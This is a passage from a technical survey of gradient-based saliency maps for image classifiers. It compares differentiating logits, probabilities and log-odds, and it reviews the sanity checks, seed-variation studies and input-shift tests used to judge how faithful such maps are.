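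Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their example with one strong feature and many weak ones, any classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary data is at most 19 per cent accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because the most reliable evidence in that example is also the easiest to tamper with. Whether photographs are like this is an open question, but people recognise objects both accurately and robustly, which suggests that at least part of the loss comes from current methods.

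A robust network can also be used only as a measuring instrument, while the standard classifier remains the model being explained. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explaining standard models from interpreting robust ones, and aims to explain standard models. The method searches for a counterfactual, an altered image that the standard classifier would label differently. An image generator produces a gradual path from the original to the altered image, and a robust network's internal responses measure how large each step would seem to a person. The standard classifier alone determines whether the label has changed. The method therefore explains the standard classifier, but it is designed to avoid changes that people cannot see, so the counterfactual would be unlikely to reveal a decision that depended on a pattern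 of that kind.

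## Whether differentiating another output restores the link to the decision

Robust training changes the classifier, so it also changes the decision that a map is supposed to explain. One can address the shift problem without retraining by differentiating an output that stays the same when the same function is added to every logit. Several outputs have this property, but they do not all give the same map.

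### Outputs that a common shift leaves alone

Let $F$ be any quantity computed from the logits. The chain rule gives $\nabla F=\sum_j c_j\nabla f_j$, where $c_j=\partial F/\partial f_j$. If a common shift does not change $F$, the coefficients $c_j$ add up to zero, and for a chosen class $i$ the gradient becomes a weighted sum of contrasts with the other classes:

$$\nabla F=\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\,(\nabla f_i-\nabla f_j),\qquad w_j=-c_j$$

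The candidates differ only in their weights. For the log-probability, the earlier formula has $w_j=p_j$, and multiplying by $p_i$ gives the weights for the probability, $w_j=p_ip_j$. The difference between two logits, $f_i-f_k$, has a weight of 1 on class $k$ and none on the others. The centred logit, $f_i-\bar f$, subtracts the mean of all $C$ logits and so gives every rival the weight $1/C$. A fifth candidate is the log-odds,

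$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=f_i-\log\sum_{j\neq i}\exp f_j$$

whose weights are $w_j=p_j/(1-p_i)$, the rivals' probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

The earlier three-pixel classifier had logits $A=2a+c$, $B=b+c$ and $C=c$. At $a=1$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, the gradients for class A are as follows.

| Quantity differentiated | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.45 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Log-probability of A | 0.67 | −0.24 | 0 |
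| Log-odds of A | 2 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Logit of A minus mean logit | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

Pixel $c$ cannot affect the label, and it is black in all five maps. Adding $10c$ to every logit changes none of the maps. The class probabilities determine all five gradients, because $f_i-f_j=\log p_i-\log p_j$.

The gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds are multiples of one another, so their maps look identical once rescaled for display. In all three, $b$ is 37 per cent as bright as $a$. It is 50 per cent as bright in the map for the difference between A and B, which ignores class C, and 25 per cent as bright in the map for the centred logit, which gives C as much weight as B although C is much less probable. In a network with 1,000 classes, the centred logit gives a close runner-up a weight of only 0.001.

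Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer the probability because training uses it. When $i$ is the correct label, the loss gradient is $-\nabla p_i/p_i$, so a pixel's whole effect on the loss can be expressed through the gradient of one probability, whereas expressing it through logits takes the gradients of all of them. If the logits were the real output and the probabilities merely a convenient way to display them, training would need target values for the logits, and the standard loss has none. Even versions of that loss that accept logits apply softmax internally.

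### Confident predictions

The usual objection to the probability and its logarithm is that their gradients almost vanish when the classifier gives its answer a probability near 1, as in the earlier example. The last three rows of the table stay the same when $a$ rises from 1 to 5.

This shrinkage matters little for a plain gradient map of a single image, because drawing the map usually involves dividing by its largest value, which cancels the shrinkage. Differentiating the log-odds gives the same map without any shrinkage. Rounding becomes a problem, however, when the probability is extremely close to 1. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes a photograph that an 18-layer network labelled "axolotl" with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when Cai differentiated the logit, but not when Cai differentiated the probability. Neural network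 software commonly stores numbers to about seven significant digits, which rounds such a probability to exactly 1 and the factor $1-p_i$ to zero. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits should avoid this.

Cai's remedy is to differentiate the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This produces a visible map for the axolotl, but only because the sum includes the raw logit. At high confidence the log-probability contributes almost nothing, so the map is almost the same as the ordinary logit map, including any shift common to all the logits.

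Scale also matters for methods that add up gradients from several inputs, because inputs with tiny gradients hardly count. Integrated Gradients is less affected, since its path from a black image usually passes through images that the network classifies with low confidence. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities for such path methods and logits for Grad-CAM. In a few preliminary tests, they found that Grad-CAM gave nearly the same results with log-probabilities as with probabilities, as expected for two gradients that differ only in scale. The results did differ for a version of Grad-CAM that sums along a path, because $p_i$ varies along it.

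### Why this class and not another

Someone who asks why a classifier chose "northern fulmar" often wants to know why it did not choose a similar bird. A logit map answers that question poorly, since features that raise one bird's logit may raise the other's just as much. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives an example with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back to the pixels by fixed rules. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for the two classes were almost the same, and both highlighted both animals. Contrastive versions of the method highlighted only the animal whose class was being explained.

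Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that the choice of output should not depend on how someone happened to build the classifier. A classifier for two classes can have a single output, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of one class, or two logits followed by softmax. They prove that, under gradient descent, the difference between the two sets of weights in the softmax version is equivalent to the single set in the sigmoid version. Explaining the single output therefore corresponds to explaining the difference between the logits, and not either logit alone. For more classes they propose the weighted contrast,

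$$\nabla f_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_j\nabla f_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp f_j}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp f_k}$$

This is the gradient of the log-odds, and so the probability gradient up to scale.

Wang and Wang very slightly changed the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, following the signs of various gradients in nine convolutional networks. Following the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy more than following the logit-gradient did. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and found the same pattern. They also learned from Wang and Wang that the limit on the change to each pixel value was 0.003, not the published 0.001.

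The ranking is expected, because a gradient-sign step is, to first order, the best small change for raising whichever output one differentiates. The result for the mean contrast, Wang and Wang's term for the centred logit multiplied by $C/(C-1)$, is more informative. In the replication, gradient-sign steps on the mean contrast, like those on the raw logit, raised the logit rather than the probability or the accuracy. A gradient can therefore be free of any arbitrary shift and still be a poor guide to how the classes compete.

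Wang and Wang's other main experiment used larger changes. They computed Grad-CAM maps for a network that recognises 200 bird species, choosing photographs for which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a map marked as positive for a class, or only those it marked as negative, and blurred the rest. They then measured the class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. The figures below are for the second most probable class.

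| Regions kept | Wang and Wang | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.290 | 0.288 |
| Positive in the logit map | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| Negative in the logit map | 0.418 | 0.402 |
| Positive in the weighted contrast map | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| Negative in the weighted contrast map | 0.137 | 0.199 |

The runner-up class gained probability from both the positive and negative halves of the logit map, so the map hardly distinguished evidence for the class from evidence against it. The contrast map separated the two clearly. For one photograph of a black-footed albatross, the network gave albatross a probability of 0.221 and northern fulmar 0.731. Blurring the regions that the logit map marked as negative for albatross lowered its probability to below 0.05, while blurring those that the contrast map marked as negative raised it to 0.835.

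Blurring half a bird is a far larger change than the ones a gradient describes, so the blurring result is good evidence that contrastive maps find regions relevant to the choice between two classes. However, it applies to coarse Grad-CAM maps, not to individual pixels, and the photographs selected did not include the most confident predictions. Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the published heat-maps; theirs had much larger negative areas, presumably because they drew the maps differently.

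Cai proves a formula that explains the advantage. Let $E_j$ be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $j$, before Grad-CAM's usual last step of setting negative values to zero. The map for the probability of class $i$ is then

$$E_i^{\text{prob}}=p_i\sum_{j\neq i}p_j\,(E_i-E_j)$$

Grad-CAM is linear in the gradient up to that last step, so the formula for $\nabla p_i$ also applies to the maps. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog. Subtracting the map for "boxer" removed the highlighting on the dog.

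Taking the difference between the logits of the top class and its strongest rival is simpler but leaves out all the other classes. In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a bird's head supported both the most probable class and the third most probable, and supported the third more strongly. The weighted contrast revealed this, but the difference between the top two classes could not. Wang and Wang find logit maps better at locating the object, and suggest choosing between logits and probabilities according to the purpose.

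### A benchmark with planted triggers

The case for probabilities is weaker for pixel-level gradients. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) compared the two outputs for nine methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a traffic-sign dataset. They trained networks to give a target label whenever an image contained a planted pattern, or trigger. Each method ranked the pixels of an image with a trigger, and the researchers replaced the top-ranked pixels with the matching pixels from the clean original. If the ranking is good, this removes the trigger and the network stops giving the target label.

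Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and its relatives did better with logits. Lerma and Lucas recommend the reverse. The better output for undoing the attack varied between datasets for plain gradients, SmoothGrad, and a guided form of Grad-CAM, but the maps these methods computed from logits located more of the trigger. The difference in performance between the two outputs narrowed as the number of classes grew.

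The advantage of logits in locating the trigger may come partly from how the test is scored. A probability gradient also responds to pixels that favour a rival class, such as those of the object originally in the picture. Yang and colleagues used absolute values for the gradient methods, so evidence for the rival would look as bright as evidence for the target. Those pixels affect the decision, but the test counts them as misses because they are outside the trigger.

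Yang and colleagues also tried Wang and Wang's contrastive output, which did not work as well as the logit for plain gradients. They give conflicting accounts of how well it worked for Grad-CAM. Shah and colleagues also found that loss gradients did no better than logit gradients in tests that remove pixels with large gradients.

### Whether training removes the shift

Differentiating another output would be less necessary if training itself kept the shift small. As explained earlier, plain gradient descent cannot change the sum of the last layer's class weights, $s=\sum_jw_j$, where $w_j$ is the weight vector of class $j$. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove the stronger result that the entries of $s$ are the only independent quantities that the training of this layer conserves, whatever the data. This also holds when the layer follows a deep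 residual network.

Their theory describes training in infinitely small steps, but this particular law is exact for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, since the class gradients sum to zero at every step. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, which may vary over time, their theorem implies that

$$s(t)=s(0)\,\exp\Big(-\int_0^t\lambda(u)\,du\Big)$$

If $s$ reaches zero, the mean logit is a constant $\bar b$, the average of the last layer's bias terms. Putting this into the earlier formula for $\log Z$ gives

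$$f_i(x)=\log p(y=i\mid x)-\frac1C\sum_j\log p(y=j\mid x)+\bar b$$

The class probabilities now determine every logit up to a constant, and therefore every logit's gradient. In such a network, the determination claim holds for ordinary saliency maps.

How close a network comes to this depends on how it was trained. Eriksson and colleagues trained their bird classifier for 200 passes through about 6,000 photographs in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.001, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Momentum reuses earlier steps and here multiplies the effective learning rate by ten. By the formula above, weight decay would remove less than 5 per cent of $s$. A typical long run on ImageNet, with 450,000 steps, an average learning rate of 0.037, weight decay of 0.0001 and the same momentum, would shrink $s$ to less than a ten-millionth of its initial size.

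Adam breaks this conservation because it scales each weight's step separately. In the three-class example, suppose A is the correct label. Plain gradient descent changes the three classes' weights in proportion to 0.335, −0.245 and −0.090, which add up to zero. A simplified Adam that uses only the signs changes them in proportion to 1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, measured the effect in language models, whose output classes are tokens (pieces of text). With Adam, the length of the mean output vector was between 63 and 82 per cent of the average length of the individual vectors. When they made Adam use the same scale for all tokens, the figure fell to between 1 and 3 per cent.

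The shift could therefore be large in an image classifier trained with Adam, though probably smaller than these figures. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the effect to differences in gradient size between rare and common tokens, and most image datasets have much more balanced classes. Their models also used the same vectors for input and output.

Wang and Wang's bird maps offer indirect evidence about image classifiers. The mean-contrast Grad-CAM map looked almost the same as the raw logit map, and the two differ only by the contribution of the other classes' average. The average of the other 199 classes' gradients is small only if those gradients largely cancel, as Wang and Wang suggest. They also attribute the similarity partly to dividing by 199, but that division only turns the sum of the gradients into their average. Such cancellation is expected from the last-layer argument, since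 with 200 classes the mean weight vector starts at about a fourteenth of the typical length. However, the maps were compared by eye, on a few photographs, and at the last convolutional layer.

The gradient of the mean logit at the pixels also depends on how strongly the earlier layers respond in the direction of the mean weight vector, so a short vector does not guarantee a small gradient. Marcotte and colleagues' experiments tracked other layers, so they do not establish its size. Anyone with access to a network can measure this gradient by differentiating the mean logit, or remove it by subtracting the mean weight vector from every class's weights, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) confirms this numerically for 100 random changes that included adding one vector to every class's weights. The largest difference in any probability was about $3\times10^{-14}$,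 which is rounding error.

In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) trained a second output layer on the same features, using a sigmoid to give each class its own yes-or-no probability. Each logit equals the log-odds of that probability, so adding the same amount to every logit would change the probabilities, unlike with softmax. They tested how far a class's score fell when only the highlighted parts of an image remained. For a 16-layer network that identifies car models, the new layer reduced the average fall from 56.10 to 9.96 per cent with Grad-CAM, but increased it from 31.45 to 43.58 per cent with an older method, CAM. Even where the maps improve, they explain the new layer, while the label still comes from the original softmax layer.

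### Nearly equal losses with different gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret have a second argument, which applies even to outputs that a common shift cannot alter. Add a wave of small height $\varepsilon$ and high frequency $m$ to the loss. For a single pixel value $x_k$,

$$\tilde\ell_i(x)=\ell_i(x)+\varepsilon\sin(mx_k),\qquad \frac{\partial\tilde\ell_i}{\partial x_k}=\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial x_k}+m\varepsilon\cos(mx_k)$$

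With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, adding the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by 10. Two classifiers with almost the same probabilities for every image can therefore have completely different maps. The same kind of wave can be added to a centred logit or a difference between logits, so differentiating another output does not restore the link to the decision.

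The determination claim still holds for these outputs, because it concerns networks whose probabilities are exactly equal. The argument shows that networks with similar probabilities need not have similar gradients. The sensitivity claim also holds, but only for tiny changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the wave in this example repeats about six times between neighbouring values that an ordinary image file can store, so its derivative correctly describes only changes too small to save in the file. Over one storable step, the wave alters the average rate of change by at most 0.51.

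SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input and averages the resulting gradients, can remove such a wave. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 in the pixel multiplies the wave's contribution by $e^{-50}$. Real networks may not contain a wave this extreme, but the derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues plotted did fluctuate sharply between images that looked the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret add that loss gradients are close to zero for confident predictions, so noise left over from training could easily dominate them. This worry seems overstated for a softmax classifier. Noise in the weights affects the loss through the logits, and the loss gradient is a sum of the gradients of the logit differences between each rival class and the predicted class, weighted by the rival's probability, so high confidence shrinks the noise along with the signal.

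## Whether the maps depend on what the network has learned

A saliency map might depend more on the edges in the picture, or on the network's random starting weights, than on anything the network learned, whichever output one differentiates. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests for this. Both compare the maps of a properly trained network with the maps of a network that never learned the relevant information or has lost it. A method fails if the maps stay much the same.

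### Random weights and random labels

The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the researchers began with the last layer and worked back to the first, redrawing the map at each stage. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged. They tested Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST.

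They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the maps' pixels, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth compared the directions of the maps' edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random static, and each measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

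The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, hardly changed even when every layer's weights were random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For one X-ray, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate a child's age from the bones and for the same network with random weights.

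For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signed rank correlations fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the unsigned ones stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so on a handwritten digit with a background of zero, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the gradient. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the structure of the input into the map regardless of the weights. They add that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

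For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. They trained each network to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled training set, but it did no better than chance on new images. Maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad differed substantially from those for a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label.

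The plain gradient passed both tests, but its maps kept some similarity to the originals. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a companion paper, reports that rank correlation dropped at first, then stayed remarkably consistent as more of the network became random. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of a 16-layer network left the plain gradient with similarity scores between 0.19 and 0.42, depending on the measure.

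The architecture accounts for some of this. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative of its output $l$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the derivative is the same too. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the derivative. A random filter therefore gives a map that shows edges. This weakens the density view's explanation of the recognisable shapes in saliency maps, because an outline can appear before the network has learned anything.

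### What a pass is worth

A method that draws the same map for a trained network and a random one cannot help anyone find out what the trained one learned. Passing the test is therefore necessary for faithfulness, but as Sarpong and Commey point out, it is not sufficient. A method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting static. Any change to the weights would produce an entirely new map, so the method would pass, but its maps would show nothing about which pixels matter.

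A small modification can also make a saliency method pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes one that compares the gradients of all the labels' logits, instead of using only the chosen label's, and sets some pixels to zero. With this change, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation both pass. The change may improve the maps, but passing the checks doesn't show that it does.

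The tests also concern the weights, but a map can respond to a change in the weights that leaves every class probability the same, and the determination claim is about those probabilities. For example, adding the same input-dependent term to every logit changes the logit gradients without changing any probability.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. If an untrained network represents the image reasonably well, its map might highlight the digit, as the trained network's map should. The two maps would then be alike even if the method were faithful to both networks.

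They restate the test as a question about cause and effect, namely how much the map of an image changes when one swaps a random network for a trained one. The task confounds the answer, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test. The standard remedy is to compare the networks within each task and then average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

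Here $S(x;M)$ is the map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues in effect included only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld erased the lower half of the digit in about half of their images and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. For this network, guided backpropagation gave maps clearly different from those of a random network, even on intact digits. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted whichever object determined the label.

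The last experiment used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the photograph from one group of five classes determined the label. With both methods, the maps again differed after training. Those of a network trained to about 77 per cent accuracy highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both photographs.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. They give less reason to trust it for ordinary classifiers, since someone looking at the X-ray maps still cannot tell a trained network from an untrained one. The comparison also relies on example maps judged by eye. The plain gradient passes the test on both natural and artificial tasks, but guided backpropagation also passes on the artificial ones, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish usefully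 between methods.

### The order of the layers and the measure of similarity

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to randomising the network from the last layer down. Halfway through the cascade, the network has the form $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers and $g$ is the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must be dark at that pixel both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should partly agree.

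Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose that every unit in one group responds at least $K$ times as strongly as any unit in another group of equal size, and that a random layer combines them with normally distributed weights. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weak group matches or exceeds it with a probability of at most

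$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan K$$

which is about 3 per cent for $K=10$. They extend this result from responses to maps for gradient times input and some other methods, but not for the plain gradient, which does not multiply by the strength of the response. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, randomisation may barely affect the output. When they randomised a single layer of a 34-layer network of this kind, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

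Their other objection is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of corresponding patches in the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Random static has an expected covariance of zero with any other map, so it gets close to the best possible score. The same is true of rank correlation. The plain gradient gives some of the noisiest maps in common use, so it benefits from this. When Binder and colleagues instead covered highlighted patches with blurred copies, guided backpropagation outperformed the plain gradient, the reverse of the ranking from randomisation.

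The plain gradient still passes the test despite this objection. The same network always gives the same specks for the same image, so if the specks move when the weights change, the map depends on the weights. But the size of the drop in similarity does not measure how faithful the map is, and Binder and colleagues accept the test only as a yes-or-no check.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried several fixes to the test. They first reversed the order, randomising from the first layer upwards. Randomising a single layer reduced accuracy to chance in either order, but the maps changed more when randomisation started at the first layer. Guided backpropagation's maps, which had seemed almost unaffected in the original order, also changed more.

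Next, they averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. For both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the maps made after randomisation now looked much more like those made before it, so noise had contributed to the two methods' good scores. But the methods still differed. On a 16-layer network, the largest SSIM gap between any two of them narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34.

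Their last version does not measure similarity. It sorts a map's values into 100 bins, computes the entropy $\xi=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$ from the share $p_b$ of values in each bin, and reports the relative increase in entropy after the whole network is randomized. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient. The score relies on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disordered map, which is plausible but not obvious. No method was consistently best, and the maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten passed by a yes-or-no standard.

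Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether their results stayed steady under trivial disturbances and changed under serious ones. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, the original test averaged 0.61, the version with noisy copies 0.62 and the entropy version 0.65. The two revisions help a little, but none of the three tests is reliable enough to rank methods on its own.

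Researchers still use the tests but are more cautious about the similarity measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studies a classifier with a built-in map, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure of the test, but the brightest tenth of their patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

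Results for the same method can also vary between networks. SmoothGrad changed substantially in Adebayo and colleagues' test with shuffled labels, but *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, reports a partial failure with random weights. SmoothGrad's rank correlation was 0.81 after randomisation of the classifier and the last block of layers, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were random too. Grad-CAM's was 0.39 when only the classifier was random. The study attributes SmoothGrad's result to low-level image structure. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests a more favourable explanation, that the lower layers were intact and still responded to the same parts of the leaf.

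### Networks that differ only by chance

A random network is an extreme comparison, since there is little reason to explain its decisions. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) instead compared 30 copies of an 18-layer network that all worked well, with accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. They trained each copy on ImageNette, changing only the random starting weights and the random order of the training images.

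For each image they computed the mean $\mu$ of the 30 logit-gradients and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the part of the map that varies between networks is larger than the part they share. The plain gradient's ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 for every network design that Woerl and colleagues tried, on both ImageNette and CIFAR-10. The table gives the ImageNette results for some of the methods. They applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients rather than to the plain gradient.

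| Method | 19-layer VGG | 18-layer ResNet | 101-layer ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

If the variation is independent between networks, two maps with an SNR of $s$ have a cosine similarity of about $s^2/(1+s^2)$. For the plain gradient of the 18-layer network, this is 0.26, where 1 would mean identical maps and 0 unrelated ones. These gradients are signed, so two networks that respond equally strongly to a pixel but in opposite directions count as disagreeing, although an ordinary saliency map would show the same brightness for both. The figures therefore probably overstate how different the displayed maps would look. Sign differences don't account for all the disagreement, since the highlighted areas had almost no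 overlap for one photograph of a golf ball, but Woerl and colleagues picked that example for its variability.

The variation persisted when the training recipe changed. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent raised the ratio to 0.79, still below 1. In another comparison, giving all the copies the same starting weights raised it only from 0.694 to 0.830, so the randomness of training matters as well as the starting point. The ratio increased with network width and decreased with depth. The largest drop came from adding ReLUs or max-pooling to a linear network.

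Averaging the maps of $n$ networks leaves the part they share unchanged and shrinks the rest by a factor of $\sqrt n$. With 50 networks, the ratio of the shared part to the rest rises about sevenfold, which would take the plain gradient from 0.59 to about 4.2. Two such averages, each from 50 new networks, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. But the averaged map describes the average of 50 networks, not the one that made the decision. Woerl and colleagues mainly want to use classifiers to learn about the data, for instance which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment, so an averaged map suits their purpose. It does not suit someone who wants to know why a particular network rejected a particular scan.

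### Noise or real differences

These results could mean that gradient maps are mostly noise and therefore unfaithful. They could also mean that each map is faithful to its own network, and that networks with the same accuracy work differently.

Calculus supports the second reading with respect to sensitivity, since networks with different gradients at an image respond differently to small changes there. Woerl and colleagues' comparison of designs is consistent with this. Maps agreed best among the simplest linear classifiers, which have only one best solution apart from a common shift of the logits, and much less among networks with ReLUs, which have many good solutions.

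Studies of the networks' internals also find differences. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) compared networks of identical design trained on handwritten digits from different random starts. Their final layers were similar, which explains their similar performance, but their convolutional layers had very little in common. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examined which changes to an image leave a network's internal responses the same. Two networks with different starting weights shared many more of these invariances after adversarial training than after standard training. Standard networks therefore differ in what they respond to, which is what an input-gradient records.

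Networks with different maps do not necessarily base their decisions on different evidence. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two networks can give the same label to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. This is possible because the labels determine only where the boundaries between classes lie, not the slope of the output elsewhere. In experiments, the maps changed when the researchers altered the random seed or a single training example. Some differences between maps may therefore be unrelated to how the networks label any input. Researchers can also deliberately train a network so that its maps change while its predictions stay the same.

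Srinivas and Fleuret's deletion experiment also counts against reading each map as showing the evidence that particular network used. Two other networks' gradients were better than the baseline's own at identifying pixels the baseline could do without. A direct test would take two equally accurate networks, delete the pixels that are bright in the first network's map, and check whether the first network's performance drops more than the second's.

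The data thus support the second reading for the sensitivity claim but not for the relevance assumption. Woerl and colleagues take a similar position, attributing the variation partly to networks that focus on different features of the same class and partly to background noise. They describe the maps as incomplete rather than wrong. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats the variation as established and includes several training runs in its experiments to check that the conclusions hold despite it.

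### Shifting the input

The reverse problem would be a map that changes although the network treats the picture exactly as before. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested for this with a change in how the computer stores the image. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same digits stored as values from −1 to 0. The weights were identical. Only the constants in the first layer, called biases, differed, to compensate for the shift $m$:

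$$w^{T}(x+m)+(b-w^{T}m)=w^{T}x+b$$

Every unit therefore receives the same input as before, and both networks were 98.3 per cent accurate. The derivatives are also the same, so the plain gradient passes the test.

Gradient times input fails the test. For example, a white pixel might have a derivative of 0.5 and a black one a derivative of 0.2. In the original coding, white is 1 and black is 0, so the products are 0.5 and 0, and only the white pixel is bright. In the shifted coding, white is 0 and black is −1, so the products are 0 and −0.2, and only the black pixel is bright. Integrated Gradients passes if its baseline is a black image in whichever coding is in use, but fails if the baseline is always zero. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and Integrated Gradients failed with both baselines. The checkerboard appeared in the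 heat-map of a digit, although the shift did not affect the network's output. SmoothGrad passes if the method it averages passes, and otherwise fails.

One can defend the methods that fail, since they measure contributions relative to a reference image, and zero means black in one coding and white in the other. A user who doesn't know the coding could still be badly misled.

The plain gradient's success is an advantage over gradient times input, but it follows from the algebra and would hold for a random network too. It also does not extend to every change in how the inputs are coded. For example, halving the stored red values and doubling the first layer's weights for red leaves the network's output the same but doubles every derivative for red.

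## Whether removing high-gradient pixels harms classification

If the bright pixels in a saliency map matter more to a prediction than the dark ones, removing the bright ones should do more harm. Researchers can test this version of the relevance assumption on large sets of photographs without knowing which pixels a network uses. However, it is difficult to remove a pixel without changing anything else that affects the result.

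### Deleting pixels without retraining

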